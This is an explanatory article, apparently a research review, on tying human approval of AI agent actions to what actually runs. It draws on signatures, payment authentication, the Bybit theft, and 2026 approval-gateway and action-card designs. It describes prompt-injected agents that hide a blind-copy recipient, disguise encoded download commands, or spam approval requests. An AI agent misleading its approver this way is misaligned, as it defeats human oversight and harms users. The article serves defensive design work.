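In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command appeared where testers expected a routine one, but its text was in plain view. A tester who approved it had either not read it, not understood it or not cared, which is different from reading a prompt carefully and being misled by it. No group saw a misleading version of the command, so the experiment can't be used to measure how often disguise succeeds. That would require showing some people the plain command and others a misleading version, then comparing their answers.

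Since 86.4% of testers in that setting approved the plain command, even a perfect disguise could have raised approvals by only 13.6 percentage points, and by about 5 points late in a session. Disguise matters most when approvers are paying attention, because inattentive ones are likely to approve the plain command anyway.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, came closer to measuring deception. They gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised, without telling them to expect a trick. Only 8.6% noticed that the agent was misleading them. But the study measured whether people noticed the deception during a task, not whether they would refuse a disguised request when asked to approve it.

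People often misidentify misleading web addresses even when they are paying attention. Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, showed 94 people in the United States up to 19 addresses each, with no web page to distract them, and asked which website each address led to. Participants correctly identified 575 of 618 real addresses (93%) but only 442 of 1,105 misleading ones (40%). Reynolds and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if the participant only recognised that the address was suspicious.

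Participants were fooled more often by a correctly spelled familiar name in the wrong part of the address than by misspellings or look-alike letters. They answered correctly for 70% of misspelled names and 53% of names with foreign look-alike letters. That compares with 32% when the familiar name was in the username before an @ sign, 31% when it came at the start of a longer domain that belonged to someone else, and 26% when a long chain of labels obscured the real domain. Most participants looked for a company's name, and only 16% consistently looked for the domain.

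About 40 participants saw the addresses with the aids that browsers use, such as a darker domain name, no username and the ASCII form of suspicious foreign names. They identified 61.1% of all addresses correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others. The difference was statistically significant but small.

People probably do worse in ordinary browsing, when the address isn't their main concern. Reynolds and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which only 32% of participants looked at the address bar. They also report that Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, found no significant benefit from changing how the browser highlights a phishing site's address.

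The participants didn't realise how often they were wrong. All but three of the 94 had said they knew how to read a web address. When Reynolds and colleagues asked how they decide whether a link is safe, they most often said they checked for "https", which means the connection is encrypted but not that the site belongs to the company it appears to.

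## How do payments and digital signatures tie approval to what is shown?

Designers of digital signatures and payment systems have worked since the 1990s on a similar problem, in which a person agrees to what a screen displays but a computer acts on data the person never sees. They call the goal of making the two match "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its technology chief, Torben Pedersen, coined the term in 1998. WYSIWYS requires evidence that the text on the signer's screen was authentic, and software that refuses to sign a document somebody has tampered with.

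A digital signature alone doesn't tie approval to what is shown. Software computes the signature from a file's bytes and a private key that only the signer should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone used the private key on exactly those bytes, but not what was on the screen at the time. In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the slogan "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees a document's bits, only one of their possible representations.

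### One signed file, two readings

The same file can look different to two readers. *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents* (Kain, Smith and Asokan, 2002) describes an employee, Alice, who sends an expense form to Bob for approval. Bob signs it and passes it to Cathy, who issues the cheque. Suppose the form shows $300 when Bob opens it and $3,000 when Cathy does. Cathy checks Bob's signature, finds it valid and pays $3,000.

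Let $O$ be the file, $\sigma$ Bob's signature, and $V_B(O)$ and $V_C(O)$ what Bob and Cathy see when they open it. Cathy's check doesn't justify her conclusion:

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_B, O, \sigma) = \text{true} \quad\not\Rightarrow\quad V_B(O) = V_C(O)$$

The two views can differ because the display depends on more than the file. Kain and colleagues call the other influences hidden parameters, which include the date, the reader's computer, the reader's actions, and the contents of another file the document refers to. In tests with Word, Excel, PDF and formatted email, they made documents whose visible content changed while common signing products still reported a valid signature. In some cases the bytes had not changed, and in others the software checked the signature before the change happened.

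Some products did better. One type of signature in Adobe Acrobat made such changes easy to notice, and a product from the Canadian company Silanis blocked most of the attempts. Because of the experiments, the researchers' university dropped its plan to use one signing system.

The symbolic links in Wiz's tests of coding assistants worked like hidden parameters too, since they determined which file an unchanged path led to.

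Kain and colleagues considered several remedies. One was a document format with no content that can change, which Austrian law already required for signed documents, but they doubted that anyone could certify a rich format as safe or that offices would accept a plain one. Another was signing software that refuses documents that might change. A third was a signature that also covers the program that displays the document and every other hidden parameter, though listing them all may be impossible. In *Robust WYSIWYS* (2008), Jøsang and AlFayyadh treat the goal as consistency, meaning that a document should look the same on different computers, especially those of the signer and the person checking the signature.

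Consistency isn't enough if malicious software controls the signer's screen. The software can display one document and send another to be signed. Some web signing services send the signer's device only a hash (a fingerprint of the document, like the $h$ in the first section), so the device has nothing readable to display. Engineers call this blind signing.

### A screen the attacker can't reach

The usual answer is a trusted path, a channel between the person and trusted software that other programs can neither alter nor imitate. The channel has to protect both what the person sees and what they enter, because otherwise another program could show them a false description or press the approval button itself.

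Windows has long offered a simple trusted path for signing in. It reserves Ctrl+Alt+Delete for the operating system, so an ordinary program that imitates the sign-in screen can't respond to it. This protects a password only if the operating system itself hasn't been compromised.

A separate device with its own screen depends less on the computer. Hardware wallets, the small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency accounts, work this way, as do some of the card readers that banks give their customers. The computer sends the device a proposed transaction. The device extracts the details and displays them, then signs the data it received only after the owner presses a physical button. In Weng's description of the design, a protected chip sends the details straight to the screen, bypassing software that an attacker could alter. A compromised computer can still propose a bad transaction,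 but it can't change what the device displays or press the button.

The owner also needs a reliable source to compare the screen with. If they read a supplier's account number from an invoice on an infected computer, the malware can put the thief's number on both the invoice and the proposed payment. The device then accurately displays a number that matches the invoice. Checking the number against an old bank statement or by phone would reveal the change.

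Agents often ask for approval in a place that they can also write to. Kodathala and colleagues point to a two-week red-team study, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. It received two confirmations, both from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner. In another case, two agents were rightly suspicious of an email and tried to verify it through the owner's chat account, which an attacker might have controlled. Weng considers a terminal on a shared machine the weakest setting for approval prompts and a separate channel the strongest.

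### Payment codes that fit only one payment

European law applies the same idea to online payments. Banks must usually confirm a payer's identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and for remote payments they must also tie the confirmation to the payment. Regulators call this dynamic linking. The rule is Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*. It has four requirements:

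- The payer is aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee.
- The code the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee.
- Any change to either makes the code invalid.

The regulation doesn't prescribe how to compute the code. One method uses a secret key $k$ that the bank shares with the payer's device:

$$c = \mathrm{Trunc}_6\big(\mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{amount}, \text{payee}, n)\big)$$

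MAC stands for message authentication code, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key. $\mathrm{Trunc}_6$ shortens it to six digits, and $n$ is a new number for each payment, so an identical payment next month needs a new code.

Suppose Ana is paying her landlord €480, to an account ending in 2190. Her phone displays the amount and the account. When she approves, the phone computes a code from them, say 731904. The bank runs the same calculation on the payment it received. If malicious software has changed the amount to €4,800, the bank gets a different code, say 208577, and refuses the payment. The chance that the two codes match by accident is about one in a million.

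The timing of the change determines whether the code helps. In the table, the thief's account ends in 7745.

| When the payment changes | What Ana's phone shows | What the code covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | €480 to 2190 | €480 to 2190 | The landlord gets the rent |
| After Ana approves | €480 to 2190 | €480 to 2190 | The bank refuses |
| Before the phone displays it | €4,800 to 7745 | €4,800 to 7745 | Ana has to notice |
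| Before, on a phone with a false display | €480 to 2190 | €4,800 to 7745 | The thief gets the money |

The code therefore detects only changes made after approval. If a thief alters the payment earlier, the code will still be valid, so protection depends on the display being accurate and the payer reading it carefully. Article 5 also requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information the payer sees at every stage, including while the code is generated and used.

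People usually know a payee by name, but the money goes to an account number. Anyone who approves a prompt that shows only "Landlord" is relying on whoever attached that name to the account. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name a payer enters for a euro transfer matches the account holder's, and to warn the payer if it doesn't. Neither the check nor the code helps when a fraudster persuades Ana to send money to an account in the fraudster's name.

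Article 5 has special rules for some payments. When a card payer agrees to have an exact sum blocked, as for a hotel deposit, the code must be specific to that sum. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA), a batch file may contain thousands of account numbers, and the industry was unsure how to link a code to all of them.

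The batch rule also leaves room for individual amounts to change after approval. Suppose a company approves €1,200 for supplier A, €850 for B and €450 for C, a total of €2,500. Swapping the amounts for A and C gives C an extra €750 without changing the total or the list of payees. A bank can prevent this by including each amount in the code, but the wording of Article 5 doesn't require it. An approver who agrees to an agent's plan faces a similar problem, because a summary of the plan can stay accurate while its parts change.

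New legislation will replace the framework around these rules. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reported in April that a coming Payment Services Regulation would harmonise the rules on strong authentication. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Parliament still has to vote on the text, so it isn't law yet.

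Kodathala and colleagues use dynamic linking as a model for agents, but extend it from two facts to every argument of the action. Two facts about an email would not reveal a blind-copied recipient.

### What a passkey signature proves

Many websites now let people sign in with a passkey, a private key stored on a phone, computer or security key. The website holds the matching public key. To sign someone in, it sends a challenge, normally a long random number, and the device signs it after the user unlocks the passkey, for example with a fingerprint. The signature covers

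$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(\text{device data} \,\|\, H(\text{client data})\big)$$

where the double bar means "followed by". The client data includes the challenge and the web address of the page that asked for the signature. A fake website therefore can't pass the signature on to the real one, and someone who records it can't use it to answer a later challenge.

An ordinary sign-in signature contains nothing about a payment or an email. To use a passkey for approvals, a developer can derive the challenge from the fingerprint $h$ of the action. The signature then covers the action, and anyone with the public key can later verify that the passkey signed that fingerprint. This is better evidence than a one-time code from an authenticator app, which an attacker can use to approve a different action because the code isn't tied to any particular one.

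But the device doesn't display the challenge. As Kodathala and colleagues note, users see whatever the web page shows them. If a dishonest page displays €480 to the landlord and sends a challenge derived from €4,800 to the thief, the user's fingerprint produces a valid signature for the larger payment. Kodathala and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that the passkey signed $h$, which the signature alone proves, from the claim that the user saw the action, which also requires an honest page.

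Kodathala and colleagues point out that a passkey on the agent's own computer isn't independent of the agent, even though it would count as a second factor for a person signing in. Keeping the passkey on a phone removes that weakness, but the phone still has to get an accurate description of the action from somewhere.

Under Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard for card and bank payments, the browser shows the payee and amount in its own window and includes both in the signed data. The shop's page no longer controls the display, so the user has to trust the browser instead. That is reasonable for most purchases, but not when an attacker controls the browser.

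### The Bybit theft and readable transactions

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required approval from several people, each with their own signing key. The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer between the company's own wallets.

Investigations by the security companies Sygnia and Verichains traced the attack to Safe, which provided the web interface Bybit used to manage the wallet. Attackers had altered the interface's code so that it displayed the expected transfer but sent the signers' devices a different transaction, which would replace the program controlling the wallet. Once enough people had signed, the attackers could empty the wallet.

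The signatures were valid, and the transaction that ran was exactly the one the signers had signed. Requiring several signers didn't help, because they all relied on the same interface. A trusted screen is of little use if its owner can't understand what it displays. The signers' hardware wallets had separate screens, but these showed the request as technical data, and few people could have told from it that the request wasn't a transfer.

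Wallet makers have tried to replace blind signing with readable displays, which they call clear signing. To do this, a wallet has to interpret the transaction, because Ethereum, the network Bybit's wallet was on, stores a request to a program as a short code for the function followed by its arguments. Even amounts need interpretation, since the digital dollar USDC has six decimal places and a transfer of 250 USDC is stored as 250,000,000. A wallet that displays the stored number without adjusting for the decimal places can mislead its owner by a factor of a million.

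Two standards address different parts of the problem. EIP-712, which dates from 2017 and has wide support among wallets, covers messages that people sign for an application. The application sends the wallet a structured record with named fields, such as "recipient" and "amount", instead of a bare hash. The wallet can display the fields and compute the hash itself:

$$h = H(\text{prefix} \,\|\, \text{domain} \,\|\, \text{message})$$

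Here "domain" and "message" are both fingerprints. The domain identifies the application, and usually the network and the program that will check the signature, so that a signature made for one can't be used for another. EIP-712 doesn't stop someone from submitting the same message twice, so the application has to prevent that. Field names also don't explain everything, since a field called "operation" with the value 1 may be decisive but mean nothing to most readers.

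ERC-7730, which the hardware wallet maker Ledger proposed in 2024, adds that explanation. For each program, somebody writes a file that specifies how the wallet should label and format the fields, for example that one number is an amount of USDC and needs six decimal places. The wallet can then show "Send 250 USDC". This works only for programs that have such a file and on wallets that can use it. Otherwise, the wallet must show raw data or refuse to sign. A wrong or malicious file would produce a clear but false display, so wallet makers have to be careful about whose files they accept.

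A readable display on their devices could have helped Bybit's signers notice that they were approving a change to the wallet's controlling program rather than a transfer. It would not have guaranteed that they refused, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment showed.

### Why agents are a harder case

Weng proposes "what you approve is what executes" as the equivalent principle for agents and identifies two differences that keep developers from simply copying the wallet design.

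First, the party writing the summary may be the adversary. An attacker who takes over an agent, for instance through prompt injection, can both choose the action and write the description the approver sees. In a hardware wallet, the protected chip is outside the attacker's control and can read the transaction directly. An agent has no such component by default. Weng's solution is to add a separate program that intercepts the action just before it runs and does the trusted rendering. Approval gateways for agents work the same way.

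The Bybit theft makes this difference look smaller than Weng suggests, because those attackers also controlled both the proposed transaction and its description on the web page. But the signers had devices the attackers didn't control, and the remaining problem was to make those devices' screens readable. Someone using a coding agent in a terminal may have no independent display.

The second difference is that an agent's raw action is hard for people to read. Weng argues that the bytes of a wallet transaction make sense after light decoding, whereas an agent's action reaches the operating system as a low-level event, such as starting a program, writing a file or contacting a server, and its content may be encoded. In one of Weng's examples, the agent describes its action as applying recommended editor settings, but the decoded command downloads code from the internet and runs it.

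Wallet transactions can also be hard to read, as Bybit's signers discovered. But a wallet's program has a fixed list of functions, so someone can write a description of each one in advance. The same is true of an agent's tool such as `send_email`. A shell accepts any program or script, including one the agent has just written, so no file of descriptions can cover them all. For these, Weng's intercepting program can show only the facts it can establish, such as a connection to an unknown server.

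## What should an approval interface normalize, show and refuse?

An approval interface should convert each argument of a call to an agreed form, show the approver everything that determines what the call will do, and refuse calls that two programs could interpret differently. Researchers published several similar designs in 2026, which differ in how much of an action they display, how much of it an approval covers, and how much they leave to the developer.

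### Consent integrity

Weng calls the goal consent integrity and defines it by the four conditions from the first section: truthful rendering, faithfulness, a trusted path and binding. A mediator, which is trusted software between the agent and the rest of the computer, intercepts each consequential action and builds the approval prompt from that action.

Faithfulness means the prompt includes every fact that matters for security, even facts that an encoding hides. These facts include network connections and their destinations, running code from the network, and reading passwords or keys. Weng also lists irreversible deletion, gaining higher privileges and writing outside the trusted folder.

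A system that misses one condition can fail even if it meets the others. The Bybit signers' approvals were bound to one exact transaction, but the web page that described it to them had been altered. With Agno, a different call could run even after an accurate prompt.

Faithfulness is impossible to guarantee in general, because no software can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Weng therefore offers a weaker version that developers can build. It is defined relative to an analyzer $D$, the part of the mediator that interprets actions. The prompt must show every security-relevant fact that $D$ can reliably extract. If $D$ can't classify an action, the prompt must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The other three conditions stay the same.

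The aim is to prevent what Weng calls a silent approval bypass, in which a security-relevant action runs without the mediator showing the relevant fact or flagging the action. A mediator can avoid this without understanding every command if it flags the ones it can't interpret. But a mediator that flagged every action as uninspectable would also avoid it, and its prompts would be useless, so the quality of the analyzer matters as much as the definition.

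Weng's prototype undoes layers of encoding and replaces variables with their values. If a command runs a local script, the analyzer also reads the script. It marks the command uninspectable if it can't find the script or determine the limits of what the script does. It also records where files came from, so a file the agent downloaded counts as code from the network when the agent later runs it. For an encoded command, the prompt shows the effect first, then the number of encoding layers removed, the original command and the decoded version.

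To limit the number of prompts, the prototype lets ordinary uses of trusted tools run without asking, but an agent can misuse those tools. Trusting fewer tools reduces this risk but produces more prompts. Weng concludes that a mediator can't avoid this trade-off if it examines actions only as they reach the operating system. The prototype also assumes, but doesn't implement, a trusted path to the person and a sandbox that prevents the agent from bypassing the mediator.

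### From tool call to signed approval

Kodathala and colleagues deal with both missing parts by moving approval off the agent's computer. Their reference design, Agent Step-Up, runs a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway holds the credentials for services such as email and payments, while the agent has only a token for its session. The user answers approval prompts on a phone that the agent can't reach. An agent that found another route to those services would still bypass the gateway.

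A call that needs approval goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call, with an explanation if it has one.
2. The gateway converts the call to an effect descriptor $\Delta$ and computes the digest $h = H(\mathrm{JCS}(\Delta))$, the fingerprint from the first section.
3. The gateway's policy allows the call, denies it or requires approval.
4. If approval is necessary, the gateway stores $\Delta$ and gives the agent an identifier. The agent doesn't receive the text of the prompt or the challenge that the phone will sign.
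5. The user opens a page that the gateway sends directly to the phone. It shows a card, which is an approval prompt built from $\Delta$.
6. If the user approves, a passkey on the phone signs a challenge that contains $h$.
7. The gateway verifies the signature and stores it as a receipt.
8. The agent sends the identifier back. In a single step that no other request can interrupt, the gateway marks the approval as used, then runs the stored descriptor.

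In the last step, the gateway doesn't run anything the agent sends after approval. If the agent resubmits the arguments and their digest differs from $h$, the gateway rejects the request and runs nothing.

The effect descriptor includes the tool's name and arguments, along with a class of effect, such as read, delete, send or pay. It collects every recipient, account, path and web address into one list of targets. It also records the user, agent and session, and when the request was made and expires, but it leaves out the agent's explanation.

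The gateway writes this record as canonical JSON before computing the digest. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, explain that hashing and signing need an invariant format so that different programs can repeat the calculation. For example, these two records describe the same payment:

- `{"to": "Ana", "amount": 250.0}`
- `{"amount":2.5e2,"to":"Ana"}`

JCS converts both records to `{"amount":250,"to":"Ana"}`, so they have the same digest. It excludes records that repeat a field name, because programs differ in which value they keep.

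JCS can change large numbers because it writes numbers as JavaScript does, and JavaScript can represent every whole number exactly only up to about 9 quadrillion. The account number 9007199254740993, if stored as a number, would become 9007199254740992. Account numbers should therefore be text, which JCS leaves unchanged.

The phone signs a challenge that the gateway computes from several fields:

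$$c = H\big(\mathrm{JCS}(\{\text{tag},\ h,\ \text{id},\ n,\ g\})\big)$$

The tag gives the protocol version, id identifies the approval, and $n$ is a new number that makes the challenge unique. The last field, $g$, is the digest of any standing permission the user grants at the same time, and is otherwise empty. The fields are kept separate because, if software joined them without separators, identifier 12 followed by the number 3 would look the same as identifier 1 followed by 23.

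As with any passkey signature, the receipt proves only that the passkey signed the digest. The design therefore depends on the gateway's page showing the card that matches the digest, and on the user reading the card's trusted fields instead of the agent's explanation. It also depends on nobody else registering a first passkey in the user's name, so the gateway requires a one-time token that reaches the user through a separate channel.

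### A rule for each type of argument

JCS puts fields in order but doesn't distinguish a file path from an email address. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require each tool to declare its arguments and their types, and they normalize each type differently.

| Argument | Rule | What the rule loses |
|---|---|---|
| File path | Make it absolute and resolve links where possible | The path as the agent wrote it |
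| Web address | Keep the scheme, host, port and path, and reject usernames and passwords | The query and fragment |
| Email address | Convert to lowercase and encode the domain in ASCII | Capital letters, and the readable form of foreign domains |
| Command | Use a list of arguments instead of a line of text | Shell features such as wildcards |
| Amount | Allow one amount and one currency, and never add amounts up | Calls that need several amounts |

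The gateway can resolve symbolic links in a path only if the action runs on the gateway's own machine. Otherwise the card may show a link's name instead of its destination, as in Wiz's tests of coding assistants. Replacing the original path with the resolved one also hides the link. An approver should know that a supposed project file is really a file of login keys, so a better card would show both paths.

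The rule for web addresses discards the most information because it removes the query, which can carry private data to a server or tell the server what to do. Many requests would fail if the gateway contacted only the shortened address, but if it kept the query outside the digest, the query could change after approval. A tool that needs queries should therefore include them in the descriptor and on the card. The shortened address is still useful for checking whether the user has approved requests to that site before.

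Email standards allow a server to treat Joe and joe as separate mailboxes, though hardly any do. On such a server, the lowercase rule could send a message to the wrong person, because the gateway runs the stored form. Encoding the domain exposes look-alike letters, but it also turns müller.example into xn--mller-kva.example, which Müller's customers may not recognise. The 2003 version of the encoding standard turns faß.example into fass.example, a different name, whereas the 2008 version keeps them apart, so the gateway and the mail software must use the same version.

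Under the rule for commands, an agent that needs a wildcard or wants to pass one command's output to another must start a shell explicitly and give it a script as an argument. This is less convenient, but it makes the script easy to detect.

The rule for amounts prevents a second figure from offsetting the first when software checks a payment against a limit. It also stops a call from including an invoice's net price, tax and total as separate amounts, so the tool should accept only the total.

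The gateway refuses any argument that the tool hasn't declared. Including an unknown argument in the digest would prevent later changes to it, but the gateway couldn't interpret it and the approver wouldn't know what it did. A tool with no declared arguments always needs approval, and the card flags it.

### Six rules for the card

The card has to present the descriptor without letting the agent control the layout. Kodathala and colleagues use six rules:

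1. Put text in quotation marks and show each value's type. The word "true" and the logical value true then look different.
2. Replace characters outside a list of printable ones with visible codes and flag them. Collapse a run of blank characters into a marker that gives their number. Shorten long values, with a warning and a button to expand them.
3. Keep argument names in their own section, each with the prefix "arg.". An argument called "Target" then can't pass for the card's own label.
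4. Treat every recipient, account, web address and path as a target. List all of them in the title and check each for a first-time recipient.
5. Flag any call that gives a shell or programming language a script as an argument.
6. Collapse the agent's explanation by default and label it untrusted.

The rules aim to give different actions different cards. If $V(\Delta)$ is the card for a descriptor, then

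$$V(\Delta_1) = V(\Delta_2) \implies \Delta_1 = \Delta_2$$

Without this property, two payments to different accounts could produce the same card, and an approver couldn't tell the payments apart however carefully they read it. Binding wouldn't help, because it would only ensure that the gateway ran the payment stored behind the card, which might not be the one the approver intended.

A card can meet the formula without helping the approver. The digest shown on this design's card would distinguish two actions by itself, but few people would compare it with anything, so the difference needs to appear in a fact the approver understands. Two long messages that differ only near the end also look nearly the same until the approver expands them.

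The second rule needs care with languages other than English. If the list of printable characters contained only English letters, the card would turn a Greek or Japanese message into codes, but allowing every alphabet would leave look-alike letters in place. The card could show the message in its own script and warn when a name has the same skeleton as a familiar one. It could also offer a second view that reveals the invisible characters that Persian and Sinhala need.

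### The blind copy on two cards

Kodathala and colleagues use the blind-copy email from the first section to illustrate the difference between narration and trusted rendering. The user's boss is boss@example.test, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to collector@example.test.

| | Narrated view | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The agent | The gateway, from the descriptor |
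| Title | A general request for approval | SEND, followed by both addresses |
| Risk note | None | Two recipients, with both addresses |
| Blind copy | Missing | A separate argument, `arg.bcc` |
| Message body | Missing | Present |
| Agent's explanation | The main content | In a box marked untrusted |

In both versions, the agent describes the action as sending report.txt to the boss with the subject "Weekly report" and leaves out the second recipient.

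The trusted card puts the second address in its title because the gateway treats every recipient as a target. An approver can therefore notice it without knowing what "bcc" means or reading the list of arguments. If the user has never written to that address, the first-time check adds another warning. The card also shows the agent's claim that the request came from the user, marked as not verified by the gateway.

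But the card doesn't show whether the second recipient is a mistake. It would have the same layout if the user had asked the agent to copy an assistant, so the approver still has to compare the addresses with what they asked for.

### Comparing, displaying and executing

Designers often use one cleaned-up version of an action to check it against rules, show it to the approver and execute it, but these jobs have different requirements. Rule checks must treat equivalent spellings as the same. The display must be readable and reveal anything unusual. Execution must use the exact values that the approver accepted.

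| Value in the call | For comparison | For display | For execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient `Joe@müller.example` | `joe@xn--mller-kva.example` | The original address, with the ASCII domain beside it | The approved address, with its capital letter |
| A Persian message with an invisible non-joiner | A version without the non-joiner | Correctly joined letters, with a way to reveal the character | Every original character |
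| A path that passes through a link | The resolved path | The original path and its destination | The file that the software checked |

*Faramesh* (2026) describes a canonical form for normalizing actions. It gives equivalent actions identical records, regardless of the agent's framework, protocol or syntax. A company could then write one rule for deleting a customer record and apply it to every agent it uses.

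JCS lets programs exchange data in its original form and compute the digest from a canonical copy. This is safe as long as the canonical copy omits only things that can't affect the action, such as optional spaces. If it also omits a URL's query string, the digest doesn't protect it.

The gateway of Kodathala and colleagues avoids this problem by executing the canonical form. A normalization mistake can then change the action, for instance by lowercasing a case-sensitive mailbox name, but the change happens before approval and appears on the card. Another safe option is to store the original call, compute the digest from its exact bytes, and use the normalized version only for comparisons. Developers should not get approval for a normalized call and then run the original.

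An approval prompt that normalizes the text it displays can mislead the user even if the action itself is unchanged. Suppose a folder contains files named `102` and `10²`, and the agent asks to replace `10²`. If the prompt shows the superscript as an ordinary digit, the user would approve replacing `102`, but the software would replace `10²`. Similarly, removing an invisible character from a displayed file name can make a new file look like an existing one.

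Cleaning can also remove a useful warning. A command with hundreds of blank characters in the middle is suspicious, but if the prompt deletes them, the command may look ordinary. Replacing them with a marker that gives their number keeps the command readable without hiding them. Similarly, if a prompt shows only the decoded version of encoded text, the approver doesn't find out that the agent encoded the command, so Weng's prototype shows both versions.

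### Standing permissions and repeated requests

The card in Agent Step-Up includes an "allow similar" option for actions that the user expects to repeat. The gateway writes the permission itself from the approved descriptor and includes the permission's digest in the signed challenge. The user can let amounts vary up to a maximum and free text vary up to a certain length. All other arguments, including recipients, accounts, paths and web addresses, must keep their approved values.

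A permission applies to one tool in one session, with an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a limit on the total amount. This is much narrower than the rules that let many Claude Code users' agents run any Python program. An agent could still put private information in the free text of a message to an approved recipient.

The default policy requires new approval after five actions or $200 in spending within ten minutes, excluding reads, even under a standing permission. Otherwise an agent could split a large payment into several small ones that don't need approval.

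The gateway also limits the number of prompts. By default, each session can have one waiting card and make up to six calls a minute, and each user can have up to three waiting approvals across all sessions. The gateway combines identical requests and blocks the requester after three refusals. Without these limits, a compromised agent could keep asking until the user gave in.

### A card for browser agents

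*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that operate a web browser. A button on a web page can have any label, so one labelled "Save draft" may transfer money. Before the agent presses such a button, the browser reads the form behind it and extracts the kind of action, the destination, the recipient, the amount and any file to upload.

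The browser displays these facts in its own part of the window, where the web page can't alter them. "Deny" is the default answer. Irshad and colleagues, unlike Weng, implemented this trusted path in a working browser. But the card appears on the same computer as the agent, and the user doesn't sign anything, so the approval gives less protection if an attacker controls the whole computer.

The browser also uses the form's structure, not the button's label, to decide whether an action needs approval. It then compares the action with the user's instruction and displays a warning if the instruction doesn't mention an outside recipient or the amount, or if the user only asked for information. The warning helps the approver see which details came from the web page. Because the comparison relies on matching text, it can raise a false alarm about a legitimate recipient whom the user mentioned only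 indirectly.

An approval covers less than it does in Agent Step-Up. Just before the browser submits the form, software compares the recipient and amount with the approved values and stops the submission if they differ. One passage in the paper adds the type of action and the destination to this check. Neither version checks the text of a message.

The comparison ignores spaces and capitalization in recipients, and it matches amounts by their digits. If software kept only the digits, $20.00 and $2,000 would match, so it should convert each amount to a number and compare the currencies too. The published algorithm also stores only one recipient, and each matching field overwrites the previous one. In the blind-copy example, the card might therefore show only one of the two addresses, so a descriptor needs a list of targets.

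### Microsoft's toolkit and the Model Context Protocol

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit enforces rules while an agent runs and keeps records for audits (Siddique, 2026). In June 2026 the project adopted a design in which each approval applies to one exact action. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the design computes a digest of the whole action using JCS (JSON Canonicalization Scheme), uses up each approval when the action runs, and refuses the action if any check fails. It also doesn't count a language model's output as human approval.

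The toolkit leaves important decisions to the application's developer, including how to display the action, whether to ask on a separate device, and how many requests to allow. It doesn't ask the approver for a digital signature. When computing the digest, the toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's format, which may be `100.0` where JCS requires `100`. A checker written in another language could then compute a different digest and reject a valid approval, but the mismatch doesn't let an unapproved action run.

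The Model Context Protocol leaves even more to developers, since it doesn't prescribe an interface. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that tool names contain only unaccented English letters, digits and three punctuation marks, which keeps out look-alike letters from other alphabets. But a tool can have a separate display title, and two servers can offer tools with the same name. A prompt should therefore show the tool's name with an identifier for the server, whose self-declared name may not be unique either.

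The protocol also lets a server describe how its tool behaves. The client, the application that connects to the server, must treat these descriptions as untrusted unless it trusts the server. A prompt that described a tool as harmless because the server had labelled it so would have the same problem as a prompt that relied on the agent's narration.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the client to make clear which server is asking the user a question. When a server needs a password or payment credentials, it must send the user to a web page instead of asking through a form in the client. Before opening the page, the client must show the full address, including details that browsers often hide, and get the user's consent. It should also highlight the domain, which is the most important part of the address, and warn about suspicious addresses, such as those that contain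 Punycode.

The protocol comes closest to binding in its rules for resuming a call. The July 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so a server can't rely on the connection to keep track of what the user was answering. The server can give the client a record of the pending request, which the client includes when it sends the call again after the user answers.

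Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires the server to assume that an attacker may have altered the record. If the record affects what the server authorizes, the server must protect it against changes and reject it if verification fails. The specification also recommends that the record include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the request's important arguments. The server can then reject a different call that reuses the old answer.

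These rules are newer than the November 2025 specification that Kodathala and colleagues cite, and they could prevent some changes after approval. But they only recommend the digest, and each server decides which arguments are important. An answer can also be reused until it expires unless the server tracks which answers have been used. A server that does all of this can still send a misleading question, because the digest covers the call and not the words the user reads.

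| Design | Source of the displayed facts | What an approval covers | Where the user answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng's mediator | The intercepted action | The exact action | A trusted path, assumed but not built |
| Agent Step-Up | The stored descriptor | Every argument | The user's phone |
| Verifiable Action Card | The form on the web page | Mainly the recipient and amount | The browser's own window |
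| Microsoft's toolkit | The developer decides | The whole action | The developer decides |
| Model Context Protocol | Tool inputs, as a recommendation | Important arguments, as a recommendation | The client decides |

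## How well do trusted approval cards work in tests?

In tests published in 2026, cards built from the action itself exposed nearly every disguised request when the approver relied on the card's facts, but gave no protection when the approver believed the agent's narration instead. The three card studies (Weng; Kodathala and colleagues; Irshad and colleagues) had no human participants. Weng counted what software flagged, and the other two studies used simulated approvers or language models. The results therefore show whether a card contains enough information to refuse a bad action, but not how often people would refuse it.

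### What a list of trusted tools costs

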